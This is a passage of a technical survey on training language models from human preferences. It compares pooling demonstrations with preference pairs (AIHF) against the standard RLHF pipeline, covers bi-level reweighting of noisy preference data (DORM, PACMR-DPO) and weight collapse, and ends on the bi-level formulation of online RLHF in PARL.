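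Preference data are plentiful in this example. The 50 responses form 1,225 pairs, and 200 comparisons per pair make 245,000 comparisons, against 2,000 demonstrations. If the comparisons for every pair split evenly, the pooled policy gives the five missing responses 9.8% of the probability in total, close to the ideal 10%. With two comparisons per pair, it gives them only 4.5%. In the pooled likelihood, a response's absence from the demonstrations counts as evidence that people dislike it, and 2,450 comparisons are too few to outweigh that evidence. Pooling makes up for gaps in the demonstrations much better when comparisons are plentiful than when they are few.

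A fine-tuned language model gives every response some probability, so it may cover some responses poorly but leaves none out entirely. Preference pairs alone can cause a different problem, because they may not limit the probability of responses they don't include. Zeng and colleagues describe a prompt with three responses, where the reference policy splits its probability evenly between the first two and the only pair prefers the first to the second. Any policy that never writes the second response and sometimes writes the first minimises DPO's loss, even if it puts most of its probability on the third, which does not appear in the data. A few demonstrations of the first response would rule this out.

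### What the argument assumes

The pooled likelihood uses a single reward and a single $\beta$ for both kinds of data, which is correct only if people who write answers and people who compare them want the same things and choose with the same amount of noise. If writers produce A 60% of the time, labellers with the same reward gap but half the noise prefer A 69% of the time. Pooling equal amounts of both gives 65%, which is too high for the writers and too low for the labellers.

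A single reward may not exist even for the labellers. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people who each rank three answers consistently, but in different orders:

- The first ranks them 3, 1, 2.
- The second ranks them 2, 3, 1.
- The third ranks them 1, 2, 3.

Two thirds of the group prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, so it predicts an even split for every pair. Pooling more data of the same kind does not improve this fit.

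Demonstrations may also misrepresent what people like to read. Someone paid to write answers may write shorter ones than they would choose as a reader. In the case with 100 demonstrations and 10 pairs, suppose readers are evenly split but writers produce A with probability $0.5+b$. The pooled estimate then has a bias of $\tfrac{100}{110}b$. Its mean squared error, the squared bias plus the variance, exceeds that of the ten pairs alone once $b$ passes about 0.17, which means writers produce A about two thirds of the time. With 100 pairs instead of 10, the threshold falls to 0.07. With a lower weight on the demonstrations, pooling would still help at larger $b$, but it would reduce the variance less.

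Pooling is most attractive when a developer already has demonstrations, as anyone who has fine-tuned a model does. With two responses, one more demonstration reduces the variance as much as one more pair, but Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations usually cost more to collect. A developer who has to pay for new data should therefore usually buy pairs, which also don't carry the bias of the people who write demonstrations.

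The comparison also leaves the pipeline's $\beta$ untuned. Developers can fit the reward as before and then raise $\beta$ for the reinforcement learning step, which reduces the reward's influence. With 100 demonstrations and 10 pairs, a $\beta$ of about 11 brings the pipeline to the pooled answer of 0.51. But with 10 demonstrations and 100 pairs, the pipeline stays at the fine-tuned policy's 60% for any $\beta$, because the evenly split pairs give a reward gap of zero.

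However, the joint method's advantage in that second case depends on its uniform reference policy. Suppose the reference is instead the policy fine-tuned on the same ten demonstrations, which writes A 60% of the time. The joint policy's log-odds of writing A are then $\log 1.5 + g$, where $g$ is the reward gap. The demonstrations, which the reference already reproduces, and the evenly split pairs both fit best at $g=0$, so the joint policy writes A 60% of the time, as the pipeline does. This matters in practice because Li and colleagues start their language-model experiments from fine-tuned models.

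### Pooling without nesting

All of these examples can be solved without a bi-level solver, so their gains come from pooling alone. The formula for $\pi_i(R)$ makes the pooled likelihood a concave function of the rewards, and gradient ascent finds its maximum. For two responses, counting is enough. For a language model, the sum in the formula is intractable, and AIHF alternates between reward and policy partly to get samples to use in place of the sum.

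Pooling also predates AIHF. Li and colleagues cite 2018 work in which combining expert demonstrations with preferences on Atari games usually gave substantially better results than either source alone.

The AIHF experiments include two simpler variants that pool the data without training a separate reward model. Direct AIHF trains the policy on the DPO loss plus $w_1$ times the supervised fine-tuning loss. Self-Play AIHF replaces the fine-tuning loss with one like SPIN's. Comparing them with full AIHF gives some indication of how much the gains depend on the nested structure.

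### Small models on Anthropic-HH

The closest test of scarcity uses Anthropic-HH, a public set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Li and colleagues used 10,000 of the preferred responses as demonstrations and the remaining data for preference pairs and reinforcement learning prompts. They trained Pythia policies of three sizes and scored the results with Beaver, a public seven-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives the scores for the one-billion-parameter policy.

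| Method | 5,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (pairs only) | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SPIN (demonstrations only) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Standard pipeline | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Self-Play AIHF | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Doubling the number of pairs raised the pipeline's score by 0.19 and AIHF's by only 0.02. AIHF's lead shrank from 0.46 to 0.29, as one would expect if pooling mainly makes up for missing pairs. The evidence for this trend is weak, because the drop has a standard error of about 0.12 if the spreads that Li and colleagues report are standard deviations over three trials. The lead is much larger than the noise at both dataset sizes.

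The variants suggest that pooling does not fully explain AIHF's results. Direct AIHF uses the same data as AIHF, yet it only roughly matched the pipeline at 5,000 pairs and fell behind at 10,000. Some of its shortfall may come from DPO, which scored 0.25 below the pipeline at 5,000 pairs. Zeng and colleagues report a similar result on the same dataset, where a GPT-4 judge preferred a PPO-trained model's output in 42% of comparisons and a DPO-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. Isolating the effect of the nesting would require fitting a reward model once to both datasets, running reinforcement learning once, and comparing the result with AIHF. The experiments do not include this control.

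Two details of the design make the results harder to interpret. The demonstrations are the "top 10k chosen responses", but Li and colleagues do not say what ranked them. If Beaver ranked them, they would favour whatever Beaver rewards, and a method that learns its reward from them would have an advantage when Beaver scored the results. Some runs also start from a model fine-tuned on every preferred response in the dataset, so these models had already learned from far more human choices than the 5,000 or 10,000 pairs.

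AIHF beat the pipeline from both starting points and stayed closer to the fine-tuned model in KL divergence. Li and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, which shape the reward as well as the starting policy.

### Seven-billion-parameter models

In the larger experiment, Li and colleagues started from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, and used 61,100 pairs from UltraFeedback and 208,000 demonstrations from UltraChat. According to Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback pairs, and UltraChat's dialogues also came from a commercial model. The experiment therefore tests whether pooling helps when AI-generated data is plentiful, not whether it helps when human judgements are scarce.

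The results cover six benchmarks. Five test common sense, general knowledge or mathematics, and the sixth, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. The table shows TruthfulQA separately.

| Model | TruthfulQA (%) | Mean of the other five (%) | Mean of all six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.0 | 62.8 | 59.5 |
| DPO | 53.2 | 65.2 | 63.2 |
| Direct AIHF | 60.0 | 65.1 | 64.3 |
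| Self-Play AIHF | 58.3 | 65.7 | 64.5 |
| AIHF | 58.4 | 66.0 | 64.7 |

Direct AIHF's gain over DPO comes entirely from TruthfulQA. Full AIHF gains 1.6 points over DPO on average, more than half of it from TruthfulQA. The switch to online DPO at this size may explain why full AIHF has a smaller lead than on the Pythia models. Only 0.2 to 0.5 points separate AIHF from the variants without a reward model, and Li and colleagues give no spread across runs. They also have no matched run of the standard pipeline and instead use Zephyr, a published model trained on UltraFeedback, which averaged 61.7%.

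Li and colleagues also tried three weights on the demonstration loss in Direct AIHF. The average score was 63.5% at $w_1 = 0.01$, 63.8% at 0.001 and 64.3% at 0.0001. All three exceed DPO's 63.2%, and they describe the improvement as robust. But the score rises as the weight falls, even though a weight of zero would turn Direct AIHF into DPO, so either the best weight is extremely small or the differences are partly noise. The table above gives Direct AIHF's score at the weight that did best on these same benchmarks.

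These weights are far from those implied by the pooling argument. Counting each demonstration and each pair as one observation would set $w_1$ to the ratio of the dataset sizes, here about 3.4, which is 34,000 times the best weight of 0.0001. That weight is not negligible if the fine-tuning loss sums over tokens. For example, a 300-token response with a loss of 1 per token would contribute 0.03, compared with about 0.69 for DPO's loss at the start of training. Even so, the demonstrations made up a small part of the objective, so the result is little evidence for or against averaging evidence by sample size.

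RewardBench gives a cleaner test of pooling because it scores the reward model itself. Zeng and colleagues trained this reward model on UltraFeedback pairs together with UltraChat demonstrations, using the base model's responses as the rejected ones. Because these responses did not come from a policy in training, the learned reward did not depend on repeated policy updates. Its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 71.2% for a reward model trained on the pairs alone. The whole gain came from the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on each of the two chat categories and barely changed on safety.

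### Film reviews and simulated robots

Two further experiments use tasks with a known reward to show how data quality affects the result. In the first, models complete film reviews from the IMDb dataset, and a sentiment classifier serves as the true reward. Li and colleagues trained a policy on this reward with PPO, saving checkpoints during training. They sorted the checkpoints' responses by classifier score, using the best responses as demonstrations and the low- and medium-scoring responses to make preference pairs.

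With 3,000 demonstrations and 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 preference pairs, AIHF reached a higher reward than the baselines at almost every distance from the reference policy. Its reward was lower than theirs early in training and higher later. The same classifier selected the demonstrations and scored the final models, which guaranteed that the demonstrations were good by the measure used for evaluation and so unbiased, as the pooling argument assumes.

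Li and colleagues also trained both methods on 1,000 pairs and 1,000 demonstrations, and used each method's reward model to score responses from that method's policy. AIHF's scores were distributed much like the classifier's, but the pipeline's were not. This suggests that AIHF's reward model remains accurate on text from its policy. However, Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero, so raw scores can be distributed differently even when two models rank every response identically. Comparing rankings would be more informative.

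The other experiment trains simulated robots to walk or run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The true reward was again used both to sort the data and to measure the results. In all three tasks, the demonstrations were 7% to 23% better than even the preferred behaviour in the pairs. The reward model's preference data thus covered only low- and medium-quality behaviour, and a policy that improves has to go beyond what the pairs cover.

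With 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 preference samples, AIHF outperformed both the pipeline and a DPO-style method for robotics on average over three runs. AIHF started from a random policy, while the baselines started from one trained to imitate the demonstrations. That policy performed well at first, but the pipeline's reinforcement learning failed to improve it. The preference samples outnumber the demonstrations two to one, so their weakness here is their quality.

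### Limited data or unbalanced data

Li and colleagues have changed their claim about these results. In the 2024 version, they start from limited preference data but report the largest gains when either dataset is smaller or worse than the other. In its abstract, they claim large margins without this condition. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, they write that AIHF does especially well when the amounts of the two kinds of data are "unbalanced".

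That wording also covers the opposite case, with many pairs and few demonstrations. The support for that case is a calculation with 10 demonstrations and 100 pairs, and the advantage there disappears once the joint method uses the fine-tuned policy as its reference. All the language-model experiments have at least as many demonstrations as pairs, and only the robot experiment has more preference data than demonstrations.

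## Weighting a large noisy set by a small trusted one

In AIHF, the developer sets a single weight $w_1$ by hand for all the demonstrations. The other main bi-level arrangement learns the weights, possibly one for each preference pair. It suits a developer who has a large set of pairs of uneven quality and a small trusted set.

### Weights as the upper-level variable

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on pair $i$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. It can be the Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model or the DPO loss of a policy. Let $L_T(\theta)$ be the average loss on the trusted set. The weights $w_i \ge 0$ solve

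$$\min_w \; L_T(\theta^*(w)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(w) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

A weight of zero removes a pair, so selecting a subset of the data is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) treats selection and reweighting as two of the main ways to improve training data. The upper level can have more than 100,000 variables when each pair has its own weight, whereas ScaleBiO uses one weight per source.

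Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, assume that both levels use the same loss and that the large set covers everything found in the trusted distribution. In this idealised case, an optimal weight for an example is its frequency in the trusted distribution divided by its frequency in the large set. If coding questions make up 5% of the pairs in the large set and 20% of the trusted ones, and the two sets are otherwise alike, coding pairs get a weight of 4 and all other pairs a weight of 0.84.

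### The one-step weight gradient

A common shortcut for estimating the hypergradient, which goes back to *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018), considers only the next training step. Let $g_i = \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$ be the gradient of the loss on pair $i$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the model to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i\, g_i.$$

Raising $w_i$ by a small amount shifts $\theta'$ by $-\eta\, g_i$ times that amount. By the chain rule, the trusted loss after the step changes at the rate

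$$\frac{\partial L_T(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\,\big\langle \nabla L_T(\theta'),\, g_i \big\rangle.$$

The inner product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A pair therefore gains weight if training on it would lower the trusted loss, and loses weight if it would raise that loss. The rule does not use the pair's source or the annotator's reputation.

For preference pairs one can go a step further. Let $m_i$ be the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response, so that $\ell_i = -\log\sigma(m_i)$ and $g_i = -\sigma(-m_i)\nabla m_i$. For a trusted set with a single pair $j$ and a small learning rate, the derivative is approximately

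$$-\eta\;\sigma(-m_i)\,\sigma(-m_j)\,\langle \nabla m_i, \nabla m_j\rangle.$$

If pair $i$ is a copy of the trusted pair with its label flipped, $\nabla m_i = -\nabla m_j$, so the derivative is positive and the pair loses weight. The factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to the opposite label. A pair that the model already orders as labelled, with a gap of 4, has a factor of only 0.018, so its weight barely changes. The factor $\sigma(-m_j)$ likewise shrinks as the model fits the trusted pair, so the weights stop changing once the model fits the whole trusted set.

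Many methods divide the weights by their sum $S$, so that raising one weight lowers the influence of the others. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) sets up the one-step calculation for this case. Carrying it through gives

$$\frac{\partial L_T(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\frac{\eta}{S}\,\big\langle \nabla L_T(\theta'),\, g_i - \bar g \big\rangle,$$

where $\bar g$ is the weighted average of all the gradients. A pair now has to help more than the average pair does in order to gain weight.

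The two-source example from the first section can be used to compare the shortcut with the exact hypergradient. The sources have means 1 and 5, the trusted mean is 2, and the hyper-objective is $(3-4w)^2$. At $w = 0.5$ the fitted value is 3, the trusted gradient is 2, and the source gradients are 4 and $-4$. Raising $w$ also lowers $1-w$, so the one-step derivative is $-\eta \cdot 2 \cdot 4 + \eta \cdot 2 \cdot (-4) = -16\eta$. The exact hypergradient is $-8$. Both are negative, so a descent step on either one raises the weight of the source with mean 1. They are equal when $\eta = 0.5$.

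That value of $\eta$ is the inverse of the lower-level loss's second derivative, which is 2. In general, Ivanova and Ablin write the exact hypergradient for example $i$ as $-\langle g_i, H^{-1}\nabla L_T\rangle$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the weighted training loss. The one-step version replaces $H^{-1}$ with the learning rate. In a large network the curvature differs greatly between directions, so no single learning rate matches $H^{-1}$, and the one-step version can misestimate the influence of pairs whose effect builds up slowly over training.

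### How a small trusted set can mislead

In the same example, the best weight for a trusted mean of $m$ is $w = (5-m)/4$. A real trusted set gives only an estimate of $m$. With 16 examples and a standard deviation of 4, the estimate has a standard error of 1, and an error of that size moves $w$ by 0.25. If the trusted examples average 3 when the true mean is 2, the upper level sets $w = 0.5$, the fitted value is 3, and the loss against the true mean rises from 0 to 1. The loss against the trusted average is still 0, so the mistake would show up only on separate held-out data.

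In this one-number example, weighting offers no protection against a noisy trusted set. It can help only when the model has more parameters than the weights can adjust independently. Suppose $y$ has 100 coordinates, the two sources have different mean vectors, and the true target lies on the line between them. If the trusted average has a standard error of 1 in every coordinate, using it directly as the estimate gives an expected squared error of 100. Using it only to choose a single weight between the sources gives an expected squared error of about 1, because only the noise along the line affects the result. This advantage shrinks as the weights become able to move the model in more independent directions, and with one weight per pair there may be many.

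Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, prove a stronger version for linear regression. Half of their source examples have slightly wrong labels, and there are fewer trusted examples than features. Training on the source data and then fine-tuning on the trusted examples leaves an error that remains however much source data there is. Choosing the subset of source data that does best on the trusted examples drives the error to zero, even with only four trusted examples. The proof assumes an exhaustive search over subsets and a constructed setting with only two informative features, so it does not show how often real preference data resemble that setting.

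### DORM

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, learn weights for the data that train a reward model. They start with a guess at the quality of each example. They run the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off, and compute the variance $u$ of the resulting scores. They also compute the disagreement $q$, the distance between the human label and the average score, divided by the spread of the scores. The starting weight is

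$$w^0 = e^{\,u-\gamma q},$$

where $\gamma > 0$ sets the price of disagreement. The formula favours examples that the model is unsure about and penalises those whose labels it confidently rejects. On 1,000 difficult examples and 1,000 with added label noise, the averages were $u = 0.23$ and $q = 0.34$ for the difficult ones and $u = 0.14$ and $q = 0.62$ for the noisy ones. With $\gamma = 1$, these averages give weights of about 0.90 and 0.62.

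The second stage refines the weights by solving a bi-level problem. The upper level minimises the loss on a validation set, which serves as the trusted set, plus a penalty $\beta\sum_i (w_i - w_i^0)^2$ for moving away from the starting weights. The solver is a penalty method that keeps a second copy of the model and needs only first derivatives. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues learn one weight per dataset instead of one per pair, so the upper level sets five weights.

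Zhang and colleagues train a 12-billion-parameter reward model on 50,000 examples from five public datasets. The validation set has between 3,500 and 10,000 examples, drawn in equal numbers from the same five datasets. It therefore mixes the sources differently from the training set, but its labels do not come from a separate, cleaner source. During training, the weights of HelpSteer2 and Magpie, a synthetic dataset, rose to about 0.3 each, while those of OpenAssistant2 and OffsetBias fell to 0.07 and 0.06. The researchers take the falling weights as a sign of noise. But each dataset supplied a fifth of the validation examples, so a low weight may also mean that the model learns a dataset's examples easily or learns the same things from the other datasets.

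The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for two validation set sizes. In the first two rows, the validation examples were added to the training data, so every method in a column used the same examples.

| Method | 3,500 validation examples | 10,000 validation examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| Starting weights only | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| Bi-level weights without the starting weights | 89.1 | 89.4 |
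| DORM | 90.2 | 91.5 |

This is a better control than the AIHF experiments had. Learning the weights added 3.8 points without any extra data, and the starting weights alone added 1.1. Another 6,500 examples added 0.3 points when used as ordinary training data and 1.3 points when used as validation data. Zhang and colleagues also gained 1.3 points by doubling the training set to 100,000 examples. Each epoch took 3.5 hours instead of 2.4.

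The comparison may make the method look better than it is, for two reasons. The reward model predicts 12 separate attributes, and a search on the validation set chooses how to combine them into one score. That search is less reliable for a model that has already trained on the validation examples, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they combined the attributes for the baselines. They also did not try tuning the five weights by hand, which would show whether the gain requires a bi-level solver or just a better mixture.

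The evidence for their claim of data efficiency is weaker than the matched comparison. DORM reached 90.5% with 50,000 training examples, while models with similar scores used between 585,000 and 2.4 million. But URM, in the same comparison, reached 89.9% with 20,000 examples and no learned weights, so much of the difference between these models comes from something other than weighting.

A further test randomly flipped training labels for a three-billion-parameter model but kept a clean validation set of 10,000 examples. DORM beat equal weights by 2.7 points with no labels flipped and by 3.6 points with 10,000 of the 50,000 flipped, so most of its advantage was present before any labels were flipped. Five dataset weights cannot single out bad labels scattered across all the datasets.

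Zhang and colleagues also used each reward model to label 40,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels with DPO. A separate reward model scored the DORM policy's responses higher than the equal-weights policy's 61.2% of the time. That reward model gets 87.1% on RewardBench, which is lower than DORM's score.

### Undoing flipped labels

Individual weights can correct label noise in a way that dataset weights cannot. As the first section explained, label noise makes DPO learn the reward gap $\log(q/(1-q))$ instead of $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$. Here $\eta$ again stands for the true share of people who prefer response $a$, and $q$ for the share of recorded labels that favour it. Qu and colleagues give labels that favour $a$ a weight $g^+$ and labels that favour $b$ a weight $g^-$. Minimising the weighted loss for one pair gives the gap

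$$u^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g^+}{g^-}.$$

The weights restore the correct gap if their ratio equals the true odds divided by the observed odds:

$$\frac{g^+}{g^-} = \frac{\eta/(1-\eta)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

Suppose 80% of people prefer $a$ and a fifth of the labels flip at random. The observed share is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. The true odds are 4 and the observed odds 2.125, so labels that favour $a$ need 1.88 times the weight of labels that favour $b$. Without weights, DPO would learn a log-odds gap of 0.75 instead of 1.39. If 90% of people preferred $a$, the ratio of weights would need to be 3.16, and if they were evenly split it would be 1. The right ratio therefore depends on the true preference, which training is meant to estimate. Giving both labels the same weight, as a single weight for the whole dataset does, leaves the gap uncorrected.

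Qu and colleagues prove that a bi-level problem finds the right ratio. The upper level minimises the DPO loss on clean preferences, and that loss is lowest at the correct gap. The lower level can reach any gap through a suitable ratio of weights, so the best weights produce the correct one. The proof rests on several conditions:

- Whether a pair enters the training set or the trusted set does not depend on its true preference label, and every pair has some chance of entering each.
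- Both levels minimise their expected loss exactly, as if data were unlimited.
- The weights and the model can take any value for each pair independently of all other pairs.

Under these conditions the trusted distribution already contains the true preference for every possible pair, so ordinary DPO on trusted data alone would reach the same optimum. The theorem therefore shows that weighting can remove the effect of noise, but not whether weighting makes better use of a few hundred trusted pairs. Qu and colleagues call the theorem an "idealized recoverability statement".

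Their practical method, PACMR-DPO, needs no clean set. A small neural network computes the weight of each pair from the policy's own implied rewards for the two responses. To train this network, the method translates prompts from the noisy data into Chinese and back into English. If the policy is at least 60% confident which response to the original prompt is better, that preference becomes a provisional label. The upper-level loss then measures how well the policy's preference for the translated prompt matches the label. The method uses the one-step gradient, and estimates the inner product for each pair by computing the pair's loss at two slightly shifted sets of model parameters. This takes two forward passes per batch and avoids storing second derivatives.

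Consistency is a weaker signal than correctness, because a policy that has learned a mistake can repeat it for both versions of a prompt. When Qu and colleagues trained a policy on unflipped data, its provisional labels matched the original human labels for 83% of the summarisation pairs that passed the confidence filter, and for 76% of the Anthropic-HH pairs. A policy trained on heavily flipped labels would probably do worse.

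The main experiments flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels on a Reddit summarisation dataset and on Anthropic-HH, then trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A GPT-5.1 judge compared each method with ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. The table gives one plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a score of 1 means equal wins and losses against ordinary DPO. The fixed-weight method uses $\sigma(u)$, the policy's probability that the recorded label is right. The method with a trusted set trains the same weighting network on 256 pairs for summarisation or 512 for Anthropic-HH, with labels checked by three language models.

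| Data and flip rate | Best other noise-robust method | Fixed weight | Network with trusted set | PACMR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Summaries, 30% | 1.52 | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.53 |
| Summaries, 40% | 1.41 | 1.37 | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| Anthropic-HH, 20% | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.45 |
| Anthropic-HH, 30% | 1.44 | 1.49 | 1.59 | 1.61 |
| Anthropic-HH, 40% | 1.24 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.24 |

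With 800 prompts, a difference below about 0.07 could be chance, even before counting variation between training runs. By that standard, learning the weights clearly beat the fixed rule in two of the six settings, summaries at 40% noise and Anthropic-HH at 30%. The method with a trusted set and the one without are indistinguishable in every setting. Either consistency is a good substitute for a few hundred clean pairs, or most of the benefit comes from what the two methods share. The second explanation is plausible because the learned weight mostly rises with the policy's agreement with the label, as it does under the fixed rule.

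The average weights indicate how much noise the method removes. On summaries with 20% flips, correctly labelled pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33, so flipped pairs carried about 10% of the total weight, half their share of the data. On Anthropic-HH with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so flipped pairs still carried 39% of the weight. The weighting removed almost none of the noise in that setting, and the score over DPO was also the lowest.

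### When the weights collapse onto a few examples

Ivanova and Ablin asked why practitioners seldom learn data weights, and traced one cause to how solvers update the two levels together. To save training time, the usual solver alternates one model update with one weight update. They studied weights that sum to one, for which the standard update multiplies each weight by exp(−step size × its hypergradient), then rescales the weights so they again sum to one.

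Suppose the model is held fixed and two examples have alignment scores of 1.0 and 0.9 with the trusted gradient. With a step size of 1, each update multiplies the ratio of the first weight to the second by $e^{0.1}$. After 50 updates the ratio is 148 to 1, although the examples are almost equally useful, and it keeps growing as long as the model does not change. A model that trained on the data would soon learn what it could from the first example, and that example's advantage would disappear.

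Ivanova and Ablin prove two limiting results for strongly convex training losses. If the weights change much more slowly than the model, the solver follows the true hypergradient. If the weights change much faster, the model ends up training on the weights reached by updating them with the model frozen. When those updates converge, in general at most $p$ weights remain above zero, where $p$ is the number of model parameters, and often only one does. Large language models have far more parameters than any preference dataset has pairs, so the bound of $p$ does not restrict how many weights remain, but the exponential growth does not depend on the model's size.

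Their experiment trained a linear classifier on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, 90% of them with wrong labels. Over a range of step-size ratios, the solver found the 800 correctly labelled images and came close to the accuracy of training on those images alone. When the weights were updated too fast, they became very sparse and accuracy fell. Slower updates avoided this, but convergence took about 1,000 times as long at the slow end of the working range as at the fast end. In their simulated regression problem, replacing the multiplicative update with ordinary gradient steps on sigmoid-based weights did not prevent the weights from becoming very sparse.

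Later methods for preference data differ from this set-up in ways that make collapse less likely. DORM has only five weights, one per dataset, and penalises them for moving away from their starting values. Its final weights ranged from 0.06 to 0.32, and at worst it would discard whole datasets. PACMR-DPO gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1 and does not require the weights to sum to one, so many pairs can keep a high weight at once. It also updates its weighting network only once every ten policy steps, in line with Ivanova and Ablin's advice to move the weights slowly.

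This advice is easy to break by accident. The size of a one-step weight update depends on the product of the model's learning rate and the weights' step size, and *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) keeps that product constant. The weights then move at the same speed however slowly the model trains. Lowering the model's learning rate therefore brings the method closer to the regime where collapse occurs, at least if the weights must sum to a fixed total.

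### Looking further ahead than one step

Driss and colleagues change the horizon of the gradient by dividing a training run into one to 20 segments and differentiating the trusted loss through a whole segment at a time. After the last segment, the model returns to its initial parameters and trains again with the improved weights. The weights start at 1, cannot be negative and need not sum to a fixed total. Performance dropped sharply when the segments shrank to a few steps, which they suggest may explain some earlier negative results for data weighting. The method requires repeated training, and in their comparison of compute against loss it needed at least four full runs to beat the alternatives.

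They tested it on reward models with half a billion parameters, using 155,577 preference pairs from Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The target data were instead preferences about science, mathematics and code, from qualified annotators or automatic checks. With equal weights, the reward model's loss on held-out target pairs was 0.663, little better than the 0.693 of random guessing. Weights learned from 6,796 target pairs lowered the loss to 0.557.

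Those target pairs could also have gone into ordinary training. Driss and colleagues compared the two uses at several budgets, with a base of 33,000 Arena pairs. At every budget, the lowest held-out loss came from using 250 target pairs to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data, rather than adding them all.

Weighting also determined whether AI labels helped on a separate target set of expert questions or on the science and coding set. Driss and colleagues combined 45,000 pairs labelled by humans with 110,000 labelled by a Gemini model. The mixture did worse than the human labels alone when all pairs had equal weight, but better when the weights were learned.

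When each pair has its own learned weight, the weights apply only to the dataset they were learned on. Driss and colleagues instead fitted a 4,609-parameter function that computes a weight from a numerical representation of the pair's text. Weights from the half-billion-parameter model improved reward models of up to seven billion parameters, and the function also worked on unseen pairs. The compute-heavy upper-level search therefore needs to run only once, on a small model.

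Unlike adding data, nesting also lets the upper level use a different objective from the lower one. Arena ranks chatbots, so Driss and colleagues wanted a reward model whose average scores put the chatbots in the right order. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.54 with equal weights, 0.57 with weights chosen to lower the usual preference loss, and 0.63 with weights chosen to improve the ranking. Training the reward model directly on the ranking objective gave only 0.33. Across nine tests on chatbots held out of training, the median correlation was 0.83 with equal weights and 0.95 with weights chosen for ranking.

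A trusted set can also contain several conflicting standards. *A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses HelpSteer's scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as five upper-level objectives. The lower level trains a small reward network on three copies of the same responses, one scored for coherence, one for verbosity and one at random. The developer states how much each objective matters, and the solver looks for weights at which no objective can improve without another getting worse. It covered at least 36% more of the range of possible trade-offs than three earlier bi-level solvers. It also found a wider range in a second experiment, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Both experiments compare solvers, so they do not measure how much the learned weights improve on equal ones.

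## Preference data that change as the model learns

All the methods described so far train on preference pairs that existed before training began. AIHF samples fresh responses for its demonstration loss, but its preference pairs stay fixed. Weighting the data only changes how much each existing pair counts. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those in the pairs.

### Why a fixed set goes stale

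Suppose a fine-tuned model answers a prompt with response A 49% of the time, B 49% of the time, and C 2% of the time. If people compare 1,000 pairs of its responses, only about 39 pairs will include C with A or B. If C does well in those comparisons, training may move the model until it writes C half the time, even though C's reward was estimated from only those 39 or so comparisons.

Labels collected after training would be far more informative. In about 500 of 1,000 pairs from the trained policy, C would appear with a different response. A developer limited to 1,000 labels could collect half before training and half afterwards, and would get about 270 comparisons that involve C.

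In online RLHF, the preference data change because each round samples response pairs from the current policy, collects labels, refits the reward model and trains the policy again. The refitting step usually treats the pairs as fixed data, although the previous reward model influenced which responses the policy generated.

### The gradient term that online RLHF leaves out

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *PARL*, made this dependence explicit in what they describe as the first bi-level formulation of RLHF. For a language model, the problem is

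$$\min_r \; -\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi^*_r}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi^*_r=\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where people label each sampled pair. In AIHF's demonstration loss, the policy affects only the likelihood of a fixed set of demonstrations. Here it also determines which pairs the upper-level average covers. Standard stochastic bi-level optimisation assumes that the lower level cannot change the distribution of the upper-level data, so its algorithms do not apply directly.

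Let $d_r(z)$ be the probability of sampling a pair $z$ and $\ell_r(z)$ its loss. The product rule gives

$$\nabla \sum_z d_r(z)\,\ell_r(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell_r(z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_r(z)\,\nabla\log d_r(z)\big].$$

The expectation of $\nabla \ell_r$ is the usual reward-model gradient. The other expectation is the term that online RLHF leaves out. It measures how a change in the reward alters the policy and therefore the pairs. To compute it, one has to differentiate the log-probability of a response under the trained policy. If the reward has parameters $\nu$, the policy has parameters $\theta$ and $V$ is the lower-level objective, this derivative is

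$$\nabla_\nu \log\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)} = -\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta V\big)^{-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta^*}.$$

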